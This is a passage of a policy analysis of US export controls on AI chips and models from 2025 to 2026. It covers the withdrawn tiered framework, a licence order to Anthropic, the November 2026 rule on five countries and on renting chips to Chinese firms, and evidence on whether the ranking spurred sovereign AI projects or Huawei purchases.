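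The earlier illustration shows how much this matters. American chips are worth 10 to a country, the alternative is worth 5, and the security conditions cost 3. Suppose the country must pay the 3 in advance and gains the extra 5 only if the rule survives. If the rule is cancelled, the country gets whatever terms come next, whether it prepared or not. With a probability *p* that the rule survives, its expected gain from preparing is:

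5*p* − 3

A government gains from preparing only if *p* is above 60%. In January 2025, with a new president a week from taking office and the industry already campaigning against the rule, a cautious government could easily have put *p* lower. It could then refuse to prepare even if it considered the conditions fair and would gladly have met them under a permanent rule.

Those who waited turned out to be right. If Merlin moved capacity from Lisbon to Madrid because of Portugal's tier, it did so for a restriction that never took effect. The Chinese stockpiling that Anthropic described was more rational, because extra chips would be useful whether or not the rule survived.

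Cancelling a bad rule can also build trust. Gawkowski, Poland's digital minister, took the withdrawal as a sign that Washington listened to allies, and keeping an unfair ranking for consistency would not have made it more legitimate. But the United States could have corrected the ranking through a procedure that gave other governments notice and a say. Instead, BIS suspended the framework by press release, and Morrison Foerster reported that BIS intended to move away from long public comment periods for future rules. A government asked to meet the next American conditions would have little warning of them and no better guarantee that they would last.

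## June 2025 to November 2026: country lists and single orders after the framework

The replacement that BIS promised in May 2025 arrived eighteen months later. Until then, the Trump administration governed foreign access to American AI by promoting exports, making agreements with individual countries, revising old lists and, in June 2026, sending a letter to a single company.

### Promotion, agreements and abandoned drafts

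In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting "full-stack" packages of American AI. A group of companies would offer a foreign buyer everything from chips and data-centre equipment to models and applications, and the US government would help with finance and diplomacy. The programme was meant to stop buyers from turning to Chinese technology, a danger critics of the framework had often warned about. But it did not relax the export controls, so a Saudi buyer still needed a licence for the chips in its package.

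That autumn the United States signed technology agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea that covered AI among other fields. All three had been in tier one, so their companies already had nearly unrestricted access to chips under any version of the rules. The agreements were statements of intent and did not create a status that Poland or Malaysia could apply for.

At least two plans for a replacement rule leaked before BIS settled on another. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported a draft that would require licences for AI chips going to Malaysia and Thailand, to stop smuggling to China. Malaysia responded that month by requiring a permit to export American AI chips or ship them through the country. BIS did not issue the draft, but it put both countries on its list in November 2026.

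Press reports in early 2026 described a much broader plan, a worldwide licence whose terms would depend on the size of a cluster or on investment in the United States. The plan was probably the text that BIS sent to the White House in February and withdrew in March. It would have restored the framework's reach and made part of the Emirati bargain, chips in return for investment, a general rule.

Meanwhile, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its policy on China itself. In January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips with case-by-case review, provided, among other conditions, that the chip was already on sale in the United States. The H200 has about the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, with more memory. Chinese companies could now apply, with some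 hope of success, for chips about as powerful as those the framework would have rationed in Poland a year earlier.

### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to obtain licences before letting any foreign person use its two most capable models, Mythos and Fable. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States as well as customers abroad, as Woodward and Rogoyski explain. Anthropic could not quickly separate its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy. The department granted exemptions on 26 June, and the models returned on 1 July.

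BIS can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without publishing a rule. This lets it respond quickly to a new danger. But a bank in Frankfurt that relied on one of the models had no regulation from which it could anticipate the restriction or learn what would lift it.

Officials had grounds for concern. According to Anthropic, an early version of its strongest model had found serious security flaws in all the main operating systems and browsers without human help. Woodward and Rogoyski write that this kind of ability reportedly triggered the order. They also cite a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on a simulated attack on a company's network. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, and a full attempt cost about £65.

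However, the order was a poor fit for that concern because it sorted users by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users, an American criminal could have kept access while the British agency that published those results would have needed a licence. Finding vulnerabilities also helps defenders, who can repair the ones they discover first. Cutting off allied governments would therefore have left their networks less well defended without stopping attackers inside the United States.

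The framework, which was still formally law in June 2026, controlled copies of a model's weights but not ordinary use of the model by foreigners. BIS had undertaken not to restrict such use at approved data centres without similar limits in the United States. The Commerce Department's letter, by contrast, restricted use by foreigners but not by Americans.

Cutting off a model also works much faster than cutting off chips. If Washington blocks further chip sales to Portugal, the chips already in Lisbon keep running for years, but a customer who uses a model over the internet loses access as soon as the supplier switches it off. The June order therefore affected people who had already built the models into their work, whereas a chip licence mostly affects future plans.

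How much such a loss matters depends on how good the next best model is. On 16 July, two weeks after Anthropic's models came back, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights, which would let users run it on their own machines. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, British and American government testers tried it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so the gap between the products customers could use was probably smaller.

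A government that lost access to Mythos in August would therefore have had a weaker Chinese substitute that Washington could not switch off. Woodward and Rogoyski do not think the loss would have been disastrous yet, because most successful intrusions still result from basic security failings. They expect dependence on foreign models to become more dangerous as the models improve.

### Five countries and an exemption for American owners

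BIS released its replacement for the framework on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Tang (2026), in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*, reports that Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. American officials are investigating whether Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, helped get Nvidia chips to China in breach of export controls. Megaspeed denies this. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions that Congress would soon scrutinize the administration's handling of chip diversion.

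The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was unusually eager to share responsibility for the rule. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. (An executive order now requires the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Foreign governments that complain to BIS are therefore dealing with an agency that has publicly said others wrote the rule.

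*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries. In practice, none of the five had faced this requirement before. Singapore's status has changed especially often. BIS exempted it in 2023, put it in the capped middle tier in January 2025, announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the cap, and now requires a licence.

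BIS says it chose these countries because of smuggling to China, but it describes the standard inconsistently. In its summary, BIS says the five present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", but a few pages later it says they pose an "unacceptable risk of diversion". A risk can be above normal and still acceptable, so a government that wanted to leave the list would need to know which standard BIS had applied.

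The Megaspeed case helps explain why Singapore and Malaysia are on the list, since the Malaysian authorities are also investigating the company's Malaysian unit. It does not explain why Brazil is on the list. Sales volume is not a reliable guide to risk either. Nvidia has attributed 22% of its chip revenue to Singapore, but only 1% of the chips are used there, according to *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, says that the vast majority never enter the country, because the sale is recorded in Singapore and the chips go straight to a buyer elsewhere. The revenue figure would therefore look suspicious even if nobody were smuggling, but the large volume of legitimate trade also makes smuggling easier to hide.

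The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS also warns that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It lists possible penalties:

- restrictions on imports from the country
- new licence requirements for chips
- a lower status in the American export control system
- blacklisting or temporary export bans for the foreign companies or people involved

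The first of these is the reverse of a worry from early 2025, when analysts argued over whether Trump would use chips to win concessions on trade or defence. Under the new rule, the US threatens to use trade to make other governments enforce the chip controls.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need the new licence, provided that BIS receives certain reports. Google can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence, while a Malaysian, Japanese or British company needs one for the same chips. Under the framework, a Japanese cloud company could have had almost the same approval as Google, and each would have had to keep less than 7% of its worldwide computing in Malaysia. BIS has now dropped that limit for American companies and no longer offers Japanese companies nearly equal treatment.

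This is stronger evidence of industrial policy than anything in the framework, because it favours American-owned data centres over local ones regardless of which are better guarded. BIS could reply that an American parent is easier to investigate and punish, which is true and relevant to smuggling. But it could have offered the same exemption to foreign companies that accepted audits and inspections, as the framework did through validated end user status. It could also have recognised that Japan and Britain have their own export-control systems.

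The country list also affects chip designers. When a factory makes an advanced chip for a designer that BIS has not approved, it must presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre processor unless certain evidence shows otherwise. The new rule removes some ways to rebut this presumption for designers in countries that need a licence. A Malaysian start-up designing a chip for cars, for example, might find it harder to get the chip made in Taiwan. The five countries therefore face new obstacles to developing their own chips as well as to buying American ones.

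### Renting chips to Chinese companies

For years BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export. It took this position in a 2009 advisory opinion and confirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on chips in Johor that it could not have received in Shanghai.

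The new rule controls the chips rather than their rental. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to a company from China, Macau or another embargoed country. An operator that already has the chips also needs a licence if it starts using them this way. Suppose a Thai data centre buys 5,000 GB300s for local customers and a year later rents 300 of them to a company in Shanghai. It would then need a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

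"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s, which is a small cluster by current standards. At the prices and power use given earlier, 760 H100s would cost about $19 million and draw less than a megawatt. They have less than half the computing power that the framework let any middle-tier company buy each year without a licence. Running at 40% of their rated speed, they would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. BIS has set the limit so low that almost any Chinese customer seriously planning to train a large model would exceed it.

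A customer might try to stay under the limit by renting 700 H100s in each of several places. BIS therefore counts data centres together if they are "linked", meaning that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Unlinked sites are of little use for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. They are more useful for running finished models, so the rule does not completely prevent this workaround.

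BIS also restricted the exemption that American export law often gives to foreign-made products containing only a small share of controlled American parts. Morrison Foerster explains that companies cannot rely on this exemption if they know that the product will end up in a data centre covered by the new control.

The exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which choose what to show users of online shops and social media, will be harder to police. BIS exempts these systems because it reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The same chips can switch from recommending videos to training a language model within a day, and the operator may not be able to tell which a customer is doing without monitoring its work closely. Customers generally dislike such monitoring.

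BIS promises to review applications for all such data centres case by case. For the newest chips, this is milder than its usual policy on direct sales to Chinese companies, which is to presume denial. Operators that already served Chinese customers above the limit before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster warns that the rule also contains "significant but contestable assertions" about whether some earlier arrangements were legal. An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion may therefore have to worry about its past customers too.

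### What BIS repealed and what it kept

The November rule formally removed most of the framework from the regulations. It ended the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights, and several of the exceptions BIS had created to soften the licence requirement. BIS had never enforced any of these provisions, so the repeal mainly brought the legal text into line with what exporters were already doing. A company in Warsaw buying 10,000 chips, for example, can now rely on the regulations rather than a press release.

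Foreign access to models was still not secure after the repeal of the control on model weights, because BIS could act by letter without a published threshold, as it had in June. Anthropic's foreign customers had more secure access under the framework's written rule than under this power.

BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing. Much more importantly, it also kept the worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule that the framework had introduced for advanced AI chips. The United States therefore still claims jurisdiction over a chip shipped from a Taiwanese factory to Warsaw, although the Polish buyer does not need a licence. If the commerce secretary decided to restrict Poland, BIS would only need to add it to the list, because the legal claim over the chips is already in place.

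### How Singapore and Malaysia responded

Singapore's two responsible ministries issued a joint statement within hours. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that they were studying the rule, talking to affected companies and asking American officials how to arrange "trusted access" for Singaporean firms. They did not condone companies using Singapore to break other countries' laws, but promised to protect legitimate companies' access to chips.

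Wong told reporters the same day that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but that it would act against businesses that used the country to get round them and could help American officials carry out checks. It had already helped with checks in June 2025, when BIS inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed. This position lets Singapore cooperate closely without conceding that American law applies on its territory. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, met Jeffrey Kessler of BIS on 17 November, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for continued access.

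Two weeks later Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised Singapore's record of cooperation. "We want Singapore to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres," he said, according to The Business Times' *US ‘impressed’ with Singapore’s export control cooperation* (2026). His praise is hard to reconcile with the list, because the United States had only just classed Singapore as a higher-than-normal risk, as Garekar (2026) notes in *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*. Perhaps Washington wants strict Singaporean safeguards to become the condition for leaving the list, which would be a sensible policy, but if so, it imposed the penalty before writing the standard.

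Malaysia has more at stake in data centres, having attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that operators should comply with the American rules. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) also reports that he planned to inform all 117 approved projects once Washington had clarified the requirements. He suggested that the rules would give investors clear direction, but said Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports by data-centre tenants: "We cannot simply accuse." Alhadjri and Zain's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports* (2026) reports that a deputy minister told parliament the next day that the government would review chip shipments with the help of customs and enforcement agencies.

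By 1 December, Johari was asking the United States for the names of companies that import advanced Nvidia chips into Malaysia. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that his officials were struggling to enforce the rules without proper customer records. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) adds that he wanted the records to prevent illegal re-exports to China. Malaysia's permit system, introduced in 2025, covers chips that leave the country, but it is of limited help if officials do not know who received the chips.

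Johari's request shows that the control gives the United States more information than it gives Malaysia. Washington will learn from licence applications and exporters' reports who buys advanced chips in Malaysia, but Kuala Lumpur will know only what Washington or the companies choose to share. This is close to what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. Yet Malaysia could face import restrictions for tolerating evasion. The United States has good reasons not to hand over every name, since a leak could warn a smuggler or expose a company's plans, but it could share enough about particular suspects for Malaysia to investigate them.

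On the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not let those conditions keep Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in the country and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he had put this position to Trump at the ASEAN summit in Manila.

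Anwar described the American condition as a requirement that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. The November rule instead covers AI chips coming into Malaysia and exempts American buyers from the licence, so he may have been describing wider trade talks. He said he went along because Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. This is almost exactly the "pragmatic acceptance" that Ikenberry and Kupchan take from Michael Mann.

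### January 2025 and November 2026 compared

| | Framework of January 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries restricted, apart from those under arms embargo | About 150 | Five new ones, plus most of those in groups D:1 and D:4 |
| Stated reason for the ranking | Protection of technology and alignment with American policy | Risk of diversion to China |
| Limit on each country | 50,000 H100s over three years | No published quota |
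| American-owned data centres in restricted countries | Limited by share of the company's computing power | No country licence |
| Japanese-owned data centres there | Nearly the same terms as American ones | Licence required |
| Time to prepare | Four months | Three days, or 90 for existing Chinese customers |

The November rule states a better criterion than the framework did. Diversion is a specific problem that a government can address by inspecting warehouses or prosecuting smugglers. The framework's ranking mixed export enforcement with friendship and economic policy, so Poland and Switzerland had to guess at the reasons for their rank. But BIS still does not publish a measure of diversion risk, and it listed Singapore although it praised the country's close cooperation.

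The new rule is worse on consultation than the January 2025 framework. Both were "interim final" rules, which an agency can put into effect before it considers public comments, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) notes of the framework. But under the framework, companies and governments had until May to object before they had to comply. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS used a 2018 export-control law to skip prior notice and comment for the new rule. There is a reasonable argument for speed, because a long warning would let Chinese companies and their suppliers stockpile chips. But BIS could still have held confidential talks with Singapore, which had already helped it carry out checks.

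Far fewer countries now face restrictions on ordinary purchases. Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and India, for instance, are not on the new list. But the United States has extended its control over what happens inside data centres everywhere. A Portuguese operator can buy as many chips as it can afford, but it has to find out who ultimately owns its customers, and it needs an American licence to rent more than a few hundred of the newest chips to a Chinese customer. These requirements are narrower than the framework's audits, investment rules and ban on frontier training, and easier to justify as a way to keep American computing power from China.

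European allies have therefore gained most from the change. Singapore, a close security partner for many years, and Thailand, a treaty ally, have done worse. Differences in smuggling may explain some of this gap. Governments can still submit comments until 19 January 2027, by which time the licence requirement for the five countries will have been in force for two months.

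## Did the ranking damage acceptance of American leadership?

By November 2026, companies in Poland and Portugal could again buy American chips without a limit on quantity. Any lasting harm the framework did there was to trust, which is much harder to measure than chip purchases. A government's public reaction may not show how much trust it lost, since an angry government may calm down within months and a polite one may quietly start to fund an alternative.

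### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence is how officials justify their spending. If a minister cites the American quotas as a reason to build a national supercomputer or buy from Huawei, the framework probably had some influence. But ministers also often give patriotic reasons for projects they wanted anyway.

A government that had lost trust in Washington might also refuse American inspections, or demand more in return for them. The Emirati, Singaporean and Malaysian governments have all cooperated to some degree since 2025. But cooperation was also the way to get chips, so it is weak evidence that they trusted Washington.

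Opinion surveys could reveal a change that officials are too careful to mention. Surveys of Poles and Germans would be useful if they included the same question about relying on American technology before and after January 2025. A general question about the United States would be a poor substitute, because few voters follow export licensing and the US changed presidents a week after the framework appeared.

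It would be better still to compare what governments did in the two tiers. Suppose middle-tier governments launched 10 projects to reduce their dependence in the year before the framework and 30 in the year after, while tier-one governments went from 10 to 25. The extra increase in the middle tier is:

(30 − 10) − (25 − 10) = 5

On these invented figures, the ranking would explain only 5 of the 20 additional middle-tier projects, since tier one had most of the same increase without any caps. Even this comparison could mislead, because the United States did not assign tiers at random, and countries that started with less computing power may have been about to catch up anyway. Tier-one governments may also have taken the ranking as a warning, and the comparison would then understate the ranking's effect.

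### Counting sovereign AI projects

"Sovereign AI" is the usual name for attempts to depend less on foreign AI. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) counts government-backed sovereign AI projects outside the United States and China, covering computing, models and data. The version published in April listed 139 projects, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a Consensus Drift post by one of the index's authors. With data up to June, the total was 184, in 67 countries.

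The timing does not suggest that the ranking started the rush. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports 51 new projects in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2024. That leaves 92 from before July 2025:

184 − 51 − 41 = 92

Half of the projects therefore began after the United States had withdrawn the framework. A decision made in anger in February 2025 could still have led to an announcement that autumn, because governments need time to find money and sites. But infrastructure projects such as data centres and supercomputers had already begun to pull ahead of model projects in mid-2024, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, half a year before the United States published the country list.

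The counts are a little unstable. The total rose by 45 between the April and August versions, but CNAS found only 41 new projects in the first half of 2026, some of which were presumably already in the April version. At least four of the additions must therefore have been older projects that CNAS had missed. CNAS's definition also requires a link to national strategic interests, so a project's inclusion in the index is not independent evidence of why the government wanted it.

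Sovereign AI is also not mainly a pursuit of countries that the framework capped. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment, and Japan was in tier one. South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan were also in tier one, and CNAS gives all three as examples of places with programmes operating in computing, models and data. Its fourth example, India, was in the middle tier and has more projects than any other country. The CNAS index lists each project's date and country, so a researcher could use it for a before-and-after comparison of tiers, but the published summaries mostly group projects by region.

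### The reasons governments give

Three projects in the index show that governments wanted independence even when their countries were in the top tier. France announced an extension to its Adastra supercomputer in November 2024, two months before the framework, and the French presidency lists Adastra among the machines that strengthen the country's "strategic autonomy". In October 2025 Spain announced a $97 million AI centre for health research. Its digital minister has spoken of boosting "the technological independence of Spain and Europe". A South Korean consortium built a large language model with government support to "reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models".

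These statements are about dependence in general, and none mentions a quota. The French and Korean projects also ran on American chips. The French extension uses AMD processors in a machine built by Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and the Koreans trained their model on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200s.

About 40% of the sovereign model projects now train a model from scratch instead of adapting a foreign one, a record share. CNAS attributes the increase to governments' fear that foreign providers might cut them off. Switzerland, a middle-tier country, built a model called Apertus from scratch. It is well behind the best models, but the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents and got better results than from one of Meta's models. The Swiss had a practical use for a model under their own control, which could explain Apertus without any resentment of the ranking.

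In a Small Wars Journal article on the framework, Murphy and Hązła collected and translated statements by Polish politicians, academics and businesspeople, and argued that the United States was sacrificing influence in Eastern Europe. Krzysztof Paszyk, then Poland's development and technology minister, said the dispute showed how easily European allies could become "collateral damage" in the contest with China. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist in Warsaw, took the rule to mean that middle-tier countries should forget about building their own superintelligence.

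This is good evidence of what prominent Poles said in early 2025, but much weaker evidence of lost influence, because the article did not compare Poland with a tier-one country or follow any decision that changed as a result. It also predicted that Poland would keep buying American weapons and hosting American troops. Neither the article nor the CNAS index isolates the effect of the framework.

### Would caps have sent buyers to Huawei?

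Several of the framework's critics predicted that countries short of Nvidia chips would turn to China. China would need chips to spare, but Huawei, its leading designer, sells weaker chips than Nvidia and fewer of them. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026), who work with the AI hardware research group Epoch AI, estimate that Nvidia's chips provide roughly 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei's.

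Memory limits Huawei's output because American controls have cut it off from the newest memory chips from South Korean and American suppliers. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as China could supply, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Chinese customers already want more than Huawei can deliver. Its main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, had sold out in China by late August 2026 (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). Huawei has raised the price of a newer chip, the 950DT, by 60%. The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a single data centre, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

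*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study from Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s in operation, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The study estimates how much power the buildings could use from the type, size and number of cooling units in satellite images, and infers which chips are inside from Huawei's sales at the time. The estimate makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centres in China, but with only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, the uncertainty about Horinger alone puts the ratio between about 3% and 12%.

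The 7% compares two sites, not two countries. China has over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, about 43% of the 56 gigawatts in the United States, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). These figures include ordinary servers as well as AI chips. China is much shorter of advanced chips than of buildings and electricity.

The next table compares these amounts with the framework's country allocation of 50,000 H100s. It uses Cottier and Bye's estimate that a 910C does about 76% of the work of an H100, and assumes that the chips Huawei offered Egypt were 910Cs. The figure for Malaysia's project is the number of chips the government would have bought if it had spent the whole budget on them at $25,000 per H100-equivalent.

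| Quantity | Approximate H100-equivalents | Compared with one country's allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's bid in Egypt (2,008 chips) | 1,500 | 3% |
| Malaysia's sovereign AI project ($494 million) | 20,000 | 40% |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre | 81,000 | 1.6 times |
| All 910Cs sold up to March 2026 (907,000) | 690,000 | 14 times |
| Colossus 2 | 1,130,000 | 23 times |
| Data centres planned in Malaysia (3 GW) | 2,400,000 | 48 times |

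All the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026 would have filled less than a third of Malaysia's planned data centres. A country that found 50,000 H100s too few could not have made up the shortfall by buying from Huawei.

Huawei's attempts to sell AI chips abroad have been small. In June 2026 it was only considering deploying them in Latin America (Patrick 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). In August it bid to supply Egypt, and the US State Department began assembling a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft (Stan 2026, *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*). The whole bid was smaller than the 1,700 H100s a year that the framework would have let one Egyptian company buy without a licence, so Washington evidently cared more about the precedent than the quantity.

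Malaysia came closer to a politically significant purchase. In early September it was evaluating Huawei's 910C for a national AI project but had not announced a supplier, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026). If it picked Huawei, it would be the first foreign government known to have formally chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian-language account of the original Bloomberg story. Two weeks later, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Huawei had put its plans for foreign markets on hold.

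The Malaysian case does not fit the prediction well. When the government was considering Huawei, Malaysian companies had been free of the American quota for more than a year and did not yet need the licences introduced in November. The project's stated purpose was control over national data, and a person familiar with the discussions told Bloomberg that the government saw the choice as purely commercial.

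China could become a bigger competitor abroad by using American chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, estimates that exports of three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Chinese companies could then build data centres in other countries. That expansion would result from looser American controls on China rather than tight quotas on Malaysia.

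### Chinese models as an easier exit

Chinese open-weight models do not have Huawei's supply problem. Once a developer publishes the weights, any number of users can copy them, and nobody can switch the copies off. The models also run on American chips, so a government can leave an American model supplier and keep its Nvidia hardware.

It also needs surprisingly few chips to get started. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights. Stored at one byte each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory:

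2,800 ÷ 80 = 35 H100s

At $25,000 each, those chips cost under $1 million. Serving many users at once would take far more chips, but even a country at the bottom of the framework's ranking for ordinary buyers could have run such a model with a small order. The quotas restricted the training of rivals to American models much more than the use of Chinese ones.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare open models to encryption software in the 1990s, when the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and the government had lifted most of the controls by 2000.

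CNAS found almost no Chinese models in sovereign AI projects before 2025, but they now appear in six countries. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE use Alibaba's Qwen, and Kazakhstan built its national model with help from the Chinese company 01.AI. The framework had put all six in the middle tier, but this is weak evidence that the ranking pushed them towards Chinese models, because most countries were in that tier. If all 18 tier-one countries are among the 67 in the index, six countries drawn at random would all fall outside tier one about one time in seven. Qwen also improved a great deal during 2025, which could explain some of its adoption. The UAE adopted it while securing far more American chips than its quota would have allowed.

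American models are still the most common choice. Of the 25 sovereign model projects that disclose which model they adapted, 14 used Meta's Llama. Since Llama's weights are open too, these governments did not have to trust Washington to keep it available.

An open model is only a partial escape, because the copy stays the same while the best models improve. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict later Chinese models, for example if someone used one to attack Chinese interests. Kimi K3 is also far behind the best closed models on some tasks. In a test by British and American government researchers, the best closed models took full control of a vulnerable program in an average of 20 out of 41 attempts, and Kimi K3 did so in none. That gap would matter less to a translation office than to a cyber defence agency.

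### The comparison with GPS

Woodward and Rogoyski cite satellite navigation as a precedent for hedging among allies. The United States used to deliberately degrade the GPS signal available to civilians. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski think the possibility of denial was enough to produce this duplication "even among friends", because a promise never to use such a power is not fully credible. They think promises about AI are less credible still, because private companies with their own shareholders and creditors control the technology.

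Galileo's history also suggests that governments still want an alternative after a restriction is withdrawn. Europe continued the project after the United States stopped degrading the GPS signal. By the same logic, withdrawing the framework in May 2025 would not have persuaded a worried government to cancel its supercomputer.

But Galileo was much easier to build. A navigation system has to be about as accurate as its rival, and satellites that meet that standard stay useful for many years, whereas AI chips and models fall behind within a year or two. AI also takes far more money. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 alone, several times what the three alternative navigation systems cost.

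Galileo did not replace GPS either. The United States and the EU agreed in 2004 to make the two systems compatible, and most modern phones use both. European users gained protection against an American cut-off without giving up GPS. A data-centre owner who wants the same protection has to buy a second set of chips and often rewrite software designed for Nvidia chips.

The comparison with GPS works better for models than for chips. A foreign customer can lose access to a model overnight, much as a GPS receiver stops working when the signal stops, but installed chips keep running. Europe's planned gigafactories would also still run on American processors, whereas Galileo did not need American approval for every satellite launch. CNAS similarly notes that national data centres reduce dependence on American cloud companies but not on American chips.

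The United States degraded GPS for civilians everywhere, without ranking its allies. If states build alternatives simply because they might be denied access, Germany and France had nearly as much reason to do so as Poland did. The GPS comparison therefore helps explain why sovereign AI projects are common in tier one, but it gives no particular reason to blame the ranking.

### Too many causes

The framework's caps never took effect, so they could influence behaviour only through what governments and investors expected. Merlin's decision to move capacity from Lisbon to Madrid may be an example. Within weeks, however, governments had other reasons to doubt the United States. Trump threatened to take Greenland from Denmark, paused military aid to Ukraine in March 2025 and announced tariffs on most of the world in April.

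The evidence easiest to connect with the ranking predates those tariffs and consists largely of protests and requests for a better tier. Most of the sovereign AI projects came later. CNAS (2026) wrote in February that the appeal of sovereign AI reflected "in significant part, unease about U.S. policy". It cited fear that Washington would change the rules or restrict access, which fits the framework. It also cited tariff disputes, doubts about American commitments and tension within alliances.

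The June 2026 order then gave every country a more vivid example of losing access. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. France had been in tier one, with almost no limits on the chips it could buy, yet the order affected it as much as Poland. Woodward and Rogoyski add that other leading American developers have reportedly agreed to let the government approve who may use their most advanced systems. In late 2026, a European minister who cites the risk of an American cut-off is probably thinking of these restrictions on models rather than a chip quota from the previous year.

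I still think the framework mattered more than its short life suggests. A Polish or Swiss official could have dismissed the tariffs and the June order as the work of one unusual president. The ranking came from an administration that had made alliances central to its foreign policy, so the danger was harder to dismiss as temporary. But this is an argument about how officials should have reasoned, and we would need interviews or internal documents to show that they did reason this way.

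### Acceptance or dependence?

Most governments tried to rise in the ranking and kept buying American technology, which is evidence against lasting damage. CNAS reports that 63% of sovereign AI projects disclose a foreign partner. Four-fifths of these, or about half of all projects, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects. Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud, for instance, is an Oracle system with more than 4,000 Nvidia processors.

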